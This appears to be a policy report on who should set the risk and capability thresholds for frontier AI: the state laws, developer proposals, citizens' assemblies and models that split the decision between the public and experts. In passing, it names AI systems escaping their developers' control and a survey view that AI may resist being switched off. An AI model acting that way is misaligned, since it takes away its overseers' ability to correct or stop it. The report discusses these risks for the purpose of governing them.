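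New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as certain smaller models trained on their outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers change it. She wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced New York's definitions with California's and let the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More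 Closely with California*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois has since enacted a law with the same compute threshold, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would adopt it nationally. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of these figures. Each legislature had some reason to copy its predecessor, because companies can follow one definition more easily than four. But the states' agreement is weak evidence that 10²⁶ is the right number, since they all took it from an executive order that no legislature had debated.

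### What legislators decided and what they left open

A law on dangerous AI can set which developers it covers, how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and what probability of such harm is too high. Legislators have answered these questions very unevenly.

| Measure | Who is covered | How severe a harm | How probable is too probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | No figure | No figure |
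| US executive order (rescinded) | Models above 10²⁶ | No figure | No figure |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
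| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California |

California's elected lawmakers judged in public which harms matter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members before a vote, sets out their choices. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Lawmakers excluded falls in share prices and the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. On the second point, they chose to regulate marginal rather than absolute risk. The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries got less attention. New York's legislature had first chosen 100, and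 the California analysis explains the three routes to disaster at length without arguing for 50 over any other figure.

Neither state has set a maximum acceptable probability. If a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill more than 50 people, it can't tell from the words "foreseeable and material" whether that risk is acceptable. SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but requires them to describe those thresholds. Anthropic could raise its automated-research threshold from a doubling of the pace of progress to a tripling, and it would meet this part of the law by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

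The European Union has also left this decision to developers, though with more supervision. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from companies, academics and civil society, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a company that signs the code sets its own risk tiers, defined mostly by capabilities, and its own criteria for judging a risk acceptable. It must justify these to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them, a role that no Californian official has. But Europe's legislators have not told the AI Office what probability of catastrophe is too high.

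SB 1047 came closer to settling the matter. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". The ban also set no number, but it would have let a court overrule a company's judgement. The first version of the RAISE Act had a similar ban, which the amendments removed. In both states, legislators voted for a limit on how much risk a developer may impose, but the governor objected to the bill and the limit did not become law.

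Supporters of the newer laws defend this restraint. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, officials check it, and legislators can later use what they learn to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that develops too fast for prescriptive rules. A statutory limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably.

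That is a good reason not to write "1 in 10,000" into a penal clause now, but a weaker reason for a legislature to say nothing. It could set a goal and leave engineers to work towards it, as regulators have done for nuclear plants. While legislatures hold back, the companies set the thresholds.

### What the developers propose

The two most detailed proposals for a federal law in 2026 came from developers, and they differ on who should make the final decision about releasing a model. OpenAI's blueprint would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release. Although the blueprint emphasises representative government, it would leave the final decision on each model to its developer. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if the centre missed its deadline.

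Khan (2026), in a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's plan never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its provisions depend, or the threshold at which they would apply to a company. She warns that legislators need the capacity to develop their own policy, because merely ratifying what companies suggest would not be truly democratic. She also notes that American agencies must normally publish a draft of a binding rule, take comments and give reasons before changing it. OpenAI's plan omits that procedure, although open consultation keeps an agency from favouring the best-informed company.

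Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. An agency would review these criteria every year. The framework also offers legislators several ways to block or deter unsafe releases. Under one, the agency could fine a developer or prohibit further releases if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. An elected legislature would thus give a public body power over the company, but whoever wrote the assessment would again decide what "significant" means.

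### Whether compute measures the right thing

Later events have supported Newsom's objection to compute thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, observed that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold even though their safeguards were weaker than those of American rivals.

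Maldonado lists other reasons why training compute can be a poor measure of danger. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and give it much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out. Two equally capable models may therefore face different rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

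A fixed compute threshold works less well over time, for two reasons. First, a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover many that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, projects roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Second, the threshold will miss more dangerous models, because developers will need less compute to reach the same capability. The Reason Foundation estimates that training efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. If that pace held from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could now use only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶.

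The best reply is that these laws use compute as an easy-to-apply filter for deciding which developers to watch, not as a measure of danger. Such a filter can be useful even if it misclassifies some models near the threshold. Europe's version handles mistakes better than California's, because a developer can argue that its model should be exempt and the Commission can add a smaller model. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper suggests regulating large companies rather than particular models, as American law does in finance and insurance. The revenue test in SB 53 partly does this, but a well-funded start-up with no sales could train an enormous model and face only the lighter duties, a gap that Anthropic's spending test would close.

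The need to update a threshold is harder to reconcile with the idea that elected legislatures should set it. A threshold soon goes out of date if only a legislature can revise it. Letting officials revise it quickly keeps it current but takes the decision away from the people voters elected. Europe lets officials make the revisions, subject to a veto by politicians. California leaves them to the legislature, after lawmakers struck out a provision that would have let the state's attorney general adjust who is covered. The state's Department of Technology must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies before it makes its recommendations, but the committee's list of required consultees does not include ordinary residents.

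### Lobbying, outsiders and voters

Lobbyists have shaped these laws, including California's SB 53. The Assembly committee lists changes that lawmakers made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and withdrew the definition of "dangerous capabilities" as a separate term. The amended text was dated September 5, 2025. The committee considered it on September 11 and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate gave its final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so the public had only eight days to debate the amended text.

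Defenders of legislatures can answer that this account exists because a public body recorded it. Anyone can see what the opponents won, who opposed the bill (including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress) and who supported it (including labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic). When a company loosens its own threshold, outsiders may see the new text but not the argument behind it. Some of the pressure is also for stricter rules. When Anthropic's chief executive called for government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Lobbying therefore makes it hard to know whether a threshold reflects what voters want, but it would be no easier to know if the decision moved back to the companies.

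A more basic problem is that a legislature's decisions can affect people who can't vote for it. Most major developers operate in California, and Brookings expects SB 53 to become a national standard in practice because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. People in Ohio or Kenya can't vote for the legislators who passed it, though a pandemic started with an AI model's help could reach them. Other legislatures can set conditions for their own markets, as the EU has done, but a company can ignore a small country's market, and no country can keep out a pathogen by regulating which models its residents use.

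A federal law would at least give voters in every state a say. The House draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Khan worries that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, Americans could spend years without either.

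Elections also make it hard for voters to influence a single threshold. A Californian who thinks 50 deaths is the wrong figure has to express that view by choosing a senator who also votes on housing, water and schools. Ballot measures let people decide a single question. In November 2026 some American voters used them to decide on data centres, but none of the measures concerned how capable or dangerous a model may be.

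## The case for giving citizens a direct say

A citizens' assembly could spend several days on one threshold and leave housing, water and schools to elected officials. Most supporters of this idea do not want to abolish legislatures. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist, wrote or co-wrote three of the main proposals. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, she objects to leaving decisions about AI *solely* to elected officials, technical experts and companies (Landemore 2026).

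### Three reasons for participation

The classic reasons come from the political scientist Daniel Fiorino's *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990). People have a right to a say in risks that others impose on them, they know things that experts miss, and they accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it.

The right to a say applies strongly to frontier AI. A worker who takes a dangerous job gets a wage and can quit, but someone who catches a virus engineered with AI may never have used an AI model and had no chance to refuse the risk. That is true however carefully the developer's experts estimated the risk. But voting for a legislator also gives people a say, so this argument supports a citizens' assembly only if elections give people too little influence over AI, or none because they live in another country.

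*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lot, starts from Drago and Laine's argument that once AI can replace human labour, powerful people lose their reason to invest in everyone else, much as oil revenue lets some rulers ignore their citizens. If so, citizens should secure a formal role soon, while companies and governments still need them.

Lay people have useful things to say about which losses matter most, but much less about how likely a model is to cause them. A nurse can't judge whether a test covers the hard steps in making a pathogen, but knows what happens on a ward when a cyberattack shuts down the records system for two days. That knowledge is relevant to thresholds like the one in California's SB 53, which counts more than a billion dollars of damage as catastrophic whether insurers or hospitals bear the loss.

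Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, say that recommendations from randomly selected groups match the wider population's preferences more closely and are more likely to win acceptance. Acceptance is the reason most open to abuse, because a company that only wants acceptance could choose its threshold first and consult people afterwards.

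*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, addresses that danger by asking innovators to anticipate consequences, reflect on their own assumptions, include the public and respond to what they learn. Inclusion means opening up discussion of a technology's purposes to people beyond the usual interest groups. The paper borrows three criteria for judging it, which are how early the public is involved, how diverse the group is, and how serious and sustained the discussion is. Readers who comment on Anthropic's policy after it takes effect are involved late. The 45 people who answered the OECD's consultation on thresholds in 2024 were involved earlier, but they were a narrow group and never met to discuss their answers. The requirement to respond also matters, because even an early and diverse discussion achieves little if the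 developer can't or won't change course.

### Demands for consent that name no process

Several prominent statements appeal to public consent, or to values that everyone supposedly shares, without explaining how to establish either. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that such AI can be safe and controllable.

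It does not specify which public must support lifting the ban, or how strong that support must be. Polls give only broad indicators of what people think of different proposals, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five differently worded national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A government could look for wording that favoured its own position, whether it wanted to lift the ban or keep it.

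The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable red lines to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". That phrase presupposes that everyone would reject the same things. Governments would negotiate the red lines, and the call includes no step for consulting their citizens.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They write that "society at large" may need the option to buy time, but they don't propose a way for society to decide when to use it.

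These omissions are defensible in a short statement meant to attract many signatures. People who agree that AI is moving too fast may disagree about citizens' assemblies, and a detailed process would give some of them a reason not to sign. But someone would have to specify that process before public consent could affect a threshold.

### What the proposals would set up

Landemore's three plans differ mainly in who organises the discussion and how quickly. She wrote the first with Andrew Sorota, a researcher, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. She published the second in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* in August 2026. The third, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), followed a month later and addressed the speed of development. A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, aims to connect citizens' discussions to the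 UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of talks in which governments and others exchange views but make no binding rules.

| Proposal | Who takes part | Who convenes it | What they decide | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global and local assemblies (2023) | People chosen by lot, with wider online input | The UN | Worldwide boundaries and a bill of rights; detailed policy locally | Left open |
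| Consultation in three tiers (August 2026) | Users of AI models, then online discussion groups, then assemblies | AI companies at first, governments and the UN later | What AI is for and what it must never do | Morally, not in court |
| World assembly on pace (September 2026) | People who reflect humanity's diversity | Independent of AI developers and national governments | The pace of frontier AI | Through mutual assurance, not coercion |
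| Citizens' Track (2026) | Members of community and global assemblies | Community groups and partner organisations | Advice for international talks and local decisions | No |

Landemore and colleagues base their 2023 plan on existing models. They cite nearly 600 deliberations with randomly selected members that the OECD had documented over 20 years, and a pilot global climate assembly held online in 2021. Their closest precedent is the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined a multilingual website with four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. The UN would commission the AI assemblies, but other groups, including leaders in AI and participatory democracy, would design and run them. Former assembly members would join the governing body, with a balance between rich and poor countries.

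By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time for that. She therefore proposed a process whose first tier would use AI models to ask huge numbers of people what the technology should do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. She argues that only a few AI companies can reach so many people at once, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users. The models would turn the answers into a draft within months. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online and correct it. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

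The result would be a global constitution for AI, closer to a list of red lines than to a set of capability thresholds. It could include a rule that no model should help an untrained person start an epidemic, but it probably could not set a limit on how much more helpful than a web search a model may be. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, also focuses on constitutions, meaning the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. He suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its exact form to further study.

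The September plan affects thresholds more directly. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang object that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a witness that all sides find credible, so that each developer can slow down, confident that the others will too.

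The Citizens' Track has done the most practical work, though on a small scale. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and organisations from Uganda, India and Latin America. It launched a white paper in July 2026 around the UN meetings in Geneva, sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September held workshops to design a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies.

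Connected by Data had earlier offered organisers five designs. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, meet in an independent global assembly, hold linked discussions in many places, or contribute through online tools. Organisers could also add AI to the agenda of an existing deliberation. Participants range from a small group chosen by lot to anyone who joins online, and all five designs produce advice. The cheapest, adding AI to an existing agenda, would leave little time to explain a threshold. A standing review of summit reports would suit thresholds better, because its members could ask each year whether companies had kept the promises they made at Seoul.

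None of these plans would let citizens overrule a developer. The British campaign Pull the Plug does ask for that kind of power. It wants the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and be bound by their decisions.

### What choosing by lot achieves

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes a lottery that gives everyone a roughly equal chance of selection. A clear advantage over elections is that members have no seat to defend or campaign to fund, and lobbyists can't court them years ahead because nobody knows who they will be.

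A small group represents a large population less reliably when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 60% of a country would favour a strict threshold after hearing the evidence. In an assembly of 100 randomly selected people, the typical sampling error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the chance that most members would oppose the threshold is about 2%. If support in the country were 52%, that chance would rise to 31%, so a simple majority vote in the assembly would be an unreliable way to settle the question.

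One reason to require broad agreement is that it is unlikely to arise by chance when the public is divided. In *AI governance*, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes a search for common ground among a supermajority. If a country were evenly split, the chance that 67 or more of 100 randomly chosen members would share a view, whichever view it was, would be less than 1 in 1,000. The drawback is that the assembly may not agree on a threshold, in which case the developer's threshold stands.

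These figures hold only if people drawn by lot all turn up and make up their minds independently. In practice many decline. For a 2024 assembly on online fraud, Tang says, Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to mirror the population. Organisers can correct for age or region, but less easily for curiosity about AI or trust in government. Members are also meant to influence each other, so one persuasive speaker can sway a whole table. Holding two or three separate assemblies on the same threshold would show how much the result depends on who happens to attend.

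Allocating seats in a world assembly would also be a problem. If 100 seats were divided by population, India and China would have about 35 between them, the United States about four, and Kenya less than one. That is fair to individuals, but the countries that would have to restrain their developers might not accept it.

### Who gives an assembly its authority

People who are not selected for a citizens' assembly did not vote for its members, can't remove them and did not hear the evidence. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that asking them to follow its conclusions means asking for blind deference. A randomly selected assembly may resemble the public without having the public's permission to decide for it. This objection is awkward for supporters of assemblies who criticise company experts on the same ground.

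Assemblies have gained real power where the wider public gave it to them or kept the final decision. In 2018, Michigan voters approved a constitutional amendment that gave the Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission the authority to draw electoral districts. The state picks the commission's members by lot from applicants. The legal scholar Sam Bagenstos notes that the amendment makes the commission the final decision-maker, excludes political insiders, guarantees money and independent lawyers, and requires extensive public participation (summarised in *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission*). In Ireland, assemblies made recommendations on same-sex marriage and abortion, and then the whole electorate voted.

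French citizens had only a promise from President Emmanuel Macron, which was a much weaker guarantee than a constitutional amendment. He said he would pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

California could copy Michigan by writing a citizens' assembly into its constitution and letting it set the thresholds that SB 53 leaves to developers. There is no global electorate that could do the same. Landemore and colleagues consider the UN the most likely source of legitimacy. In 2024, Landemore and others urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global citizens' assembly. But the UN represents governments, many of which did not win a free election.

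In her August plan, Landemore grants that a text drawn from AI users, who may not represent humanity, would have limited legitimacy. But she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. This shows that a flawed start can be worth having, but not that it has authority from the beginning, and women had to fight for generations to win the vote. Her better argument is that the draft is temporary, since each slower tier could replace it.

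She compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. States and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable chip supplies and diplomatic credibility. But governments and developers control the research and the chips, so the penalties would depend on the same powers the constitution was meant to restrain.

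### Who frames the question and picks the experts

A convenor can influence an assembly by choosing its question and its witnesses. Members asked "How can we gain the benefits of AI safely?" will probably discuss safeguards, while some of those asked "Should anyone build this?" will say no. The choice of witnesses matters just as much for frontier AI, because specialists disagree about the basic danger. In Field's survey, some researchers see AI as a controllable tool and others expect it to resist being switched off. An assembly that heard only from the first group would get a quite different account of the risk from one that heard only from the second.

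This problem affects Landemore's plans to different degrees. In the 2023 version, AI leaders would be only some of the designers. In the August version, companies would ask the opening questions through their own products. They would have an interest in steering people towards questions about what AI should do for them and away from whether a company should delay its next release. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies don't keep control of the process they start, but the UN would enter mostly at the end, after the companies had framed the debate. Her September plan with Tang avoids this problem by making the assembly independent of companies and national governments, but the assembly would then need money and access to secret test results from somewhere else.

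The best remedy is to give members control over their own work. *NPR / Planet Money Coverage of Sortition & Citizens' Assembly in Connecticut* describes an assembly whose members apparently set the agenda and made other high-level decisions about how it ran, to a degree that Landemore called unprecedented, though it still had a lead facilitator. In an assembly on a risk threshold, members could ask the more and less worried camps to nominate witnesses, hear them question each other, and call people whom neither side had suggested. Lay members still would not be qualified to judge the biology, but it would be harder for one side to present a contested estimate as settled.

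A convenor can also hear citizens' recommendations and do nothing. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's 2025 essay series, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam draw on projects in the United States and Singapore to warn that online platforms can generate plenty of engagement but no influence unless an institution commits to act. A useful commitment would come before the assembly met. For instance, a developer might promise to adopt the recommended limit or publish its reasons for refusing within 60 days.

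### When AI models summarise opinion

Few assemblies have had more than several hundred members, because people need time to speak and someone has to read what they say. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees AI tools that sort and combine opinions as a way to make assemblies larger. Landemore's first tier would be impossible without these tools.

Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether a company should release a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Seven hundred say never, 200 would allow it if the model also sped up vaccine research, and 100 say they trust no company to judge. An AI-generated summary of their answers might read, "Most people want strong safeguards and also value medical progress." This reasonable-sounding summary turns the 700 people's absolute refusal into a request for safeguards and leaves out the 100 who trust no company to judge.

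Landemore herself cites evidence that models could distort opinion in this way. An investigation by *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. They also expressed a narrower range of moral views than people hold worldwide. A global draft could therefore reflect one narrow culture while appearing to represent everyone.

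She proposes several precautions. Organisers could report results by region, so that Western concern for privacy does not hide a stronger interest in development and control of data in Africa and India. Several models could debate the draft and record the positions they took and abandoned, and researchers could use interpretability tools to look inside the models for signs of bias. The regional reports would help most. Models from a handful of companies may share the same biases, so their agreement would be poor evidence of accuracy, and interpretability tools can't yet explain everything a model does. It would also help to publish the answers, with names removed, and have people from different countries check a random sample against the summary.

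In the same essay series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise going further and replacing citizens with AI simulations of them. A simulation can guess what a farmer in Kenya would say about a threshold, but the farmer has not taken part. Taiwan's organisers used AI only to facilitate, and participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance.

### Chosen groups and lasting publics

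The political scientist Henry Farrell and others think advocates of sortition have misunderstood what makes democracy work. People form their political views mostly in families, unions, churches, parties and movements, rather than by weighing arguments as detached individuals. These groups also teach them to bargain with opponents they will meet again. An assembly takes people out of those groups to reason together for a few weekends. It may reach a sensible conclusion, but no organised group will fight for it afterwards.

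The public helped set the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The scoring formula had to weigh age, medical history and other factors, and could determine who lived. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts how doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. They argued for about ten years and reached a compromise that most could accept. The formula was as technical as many AI thresholds, but the people it affected learned enough to dispute it and stayed involved.

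Organised groups have also started to take positions on AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has signatories as different as the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Groups like these can lobby, strike and campaign at the next election if a company ignores them.

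Supporters of assemblies have two good replies. The first is that the future victims of an AI-assisted pandemic, unlike kidney patients, don't know who they are. Each person bears a small part of the risk and has little reason to organise, while developers have much to gain and organise very well. A lottery gives seats to people whom no union or church represents on this question. The second is that an assembly can be permanent. One with rotating members, as Landemore and others called for in 2024, could keep former members involved and return to the same threshold every year.

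Farrell's objection is strongest against the idea that an assembly could replace politics. Most AI proposals don't go that far, but the objection still applies to them. A recommendation to delay a profitable model would need allies in legislatures, unions or the companies' own workforces. A world assembly would start with fewer allies than a national one.

The need for time also limits what an assembly can usefully do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay by a supporter, proposes that citizens decide in advance how much risk society should bear and what officials may do in a crisis, then review afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. Citizens would not choose the response in an emergency or diagnose a technical incident, which takes speed, special knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share.

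## The case for dividing the decision between public and experts

Citizens can say how much danger they will accept, even if they can't work out how dangerous a model is. Some writers therefore want to split the decision. The public, or a regulator answerable to it, would set the limit of tolerable risk, meaning the most that people will live with for the sake of AI's benefits while someone keeps reviewing and reducing it. Experts would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit.

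Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the idea of dividing the decision between public and experts to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring a risk, and that letting experts also decide how much of it to accept is a mark of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision.

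Splitting the task would ease several problems with the other arrangements. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations becomes less useful as training grows more efficient, but a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years isn't tied to any technology, so it could stay in force while experts revise their tests every month. Voters could set that limit without learning virology. A developer that wanted to relax a capability threshold would have to show that the risk stayed within a limit it had not chosen.

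### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain how a risk threshold could be used to set a capability threshold. The risk threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Experts then build a risk model by tracing the steps from an AI system to the harm and estimating how likely each one is. They use the model to work out how capable a system could become before the estimated risk passed the limit, and set the capability threshold there.

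Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should base everyday decisions mainly on capability thresholds, with risk estimates informing those decisions but not determining them. They think regulators should set the risk thresholds, which could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improved.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) would also have regulators set the tolerable risk through democratically legitimate processes, but it adds safeguards to the calculation. Once the tolerable risk is set, a model's capability determines how strong its safeguards must be. In the paper's fictional example, a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and its developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that can't reach the required level must halt development until it can.

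Companies have not adopted the part of this scheme that involves the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that stated its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

### An invented example

Suppose that 50 groups around the world would like to release a dangerous virus. Each has a 1% chance of attempting it in a given year, and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. All these numbers are invented. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about:

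50 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000

After a public debate, a regulator sets the limit at 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000, so a new AI model may at most double the risk.

Experts have to turn "at most double" into something a laboratory can test. Say an attack involves four difficult steps and an untrained group has a 10% chance of completing each (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001). If the model helps with only one step, it can raise that step's success rate from 10% to 20% before the overall risk doubles. If it helps equally with all four, it can raise each to only just under 12%. The experts could give novices a harmless stand-in for one of the steps, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. The capability threshold would be a 20% success rate, or 12% for a model that helps with every step.

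The stricter threshold would be much harder to test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 200 novices with the model and 200 without. For a rise from 10% to 12%, they would need nearly 4,000 in each group.

The model might also lead more groups to try. If the chance of an attempt rose from 1% to 1.5%, the chance of success could rise by only a third before the risk reached the limit. Safeguards lower the risk. If a model would quadruple a group's chance of success, but its safeguards keep 80% of the groups from getting any help, the total risk is 8 in 100,000 and the developer may release it. If the safeguards stop only half of the groups, the risk is 12.5 in 100,000 and the developer may not release the model.

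*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated what a given score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for each factor. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), had tried the method. In its illustration, an expert learns that a model can solve a particular Cybench task and raises their estimate of the chance of successfully creating malware by 5%.

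### Value judgements on the expert side

In the invented example, the regulator supplied one number and the experts supplied the rest. Some of their choices were not technical.

Analysts must decide which harms to count. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a 1987 accident in Brazil in which two men looking for scrap metal opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and 50 needed treatment for contamination. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half. An analyst who counted only deaths would have missed most of the economic damage. Analysts must also decide how to add harms up. Starr noted that some people consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of days lost is the same.

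The experts also had to choose between absolute and marginal risk, and they read the limit as a cap on total risk. If they had read it as permission for any new model to double the existing risk, the second developer could have raised the risk from 10 in 100,000 to 20. After five such models the risk would be 160 in 100,000, sixteen times the limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Developers already use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

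Residents of Chester, Pennsylvania, had a similar dispute with their state's environmental agency. Their small, mostly poor and Black city already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites when someone proposed a plant for cleaning contaminated soil. The state planned to assess only the health risk the plant would add. Residents objected that they already bore more than their share of pollution, and the regional office of the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study the cumulative risk instead. Even a perfect estimate of the added risk would not have answered the residents' objection.

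A cap on total risk raises the question of which developers may use it. If the first model uses all of it, no later developer may add any risk, however useful its product. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats the tolerated risk as a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities, with expert advice on their benefits and on strategic priorities. A company might allocate most of its budget to coding because coding sells well, while a hospital that fears cyberattacks might prefer that the company allocate more to medicine.

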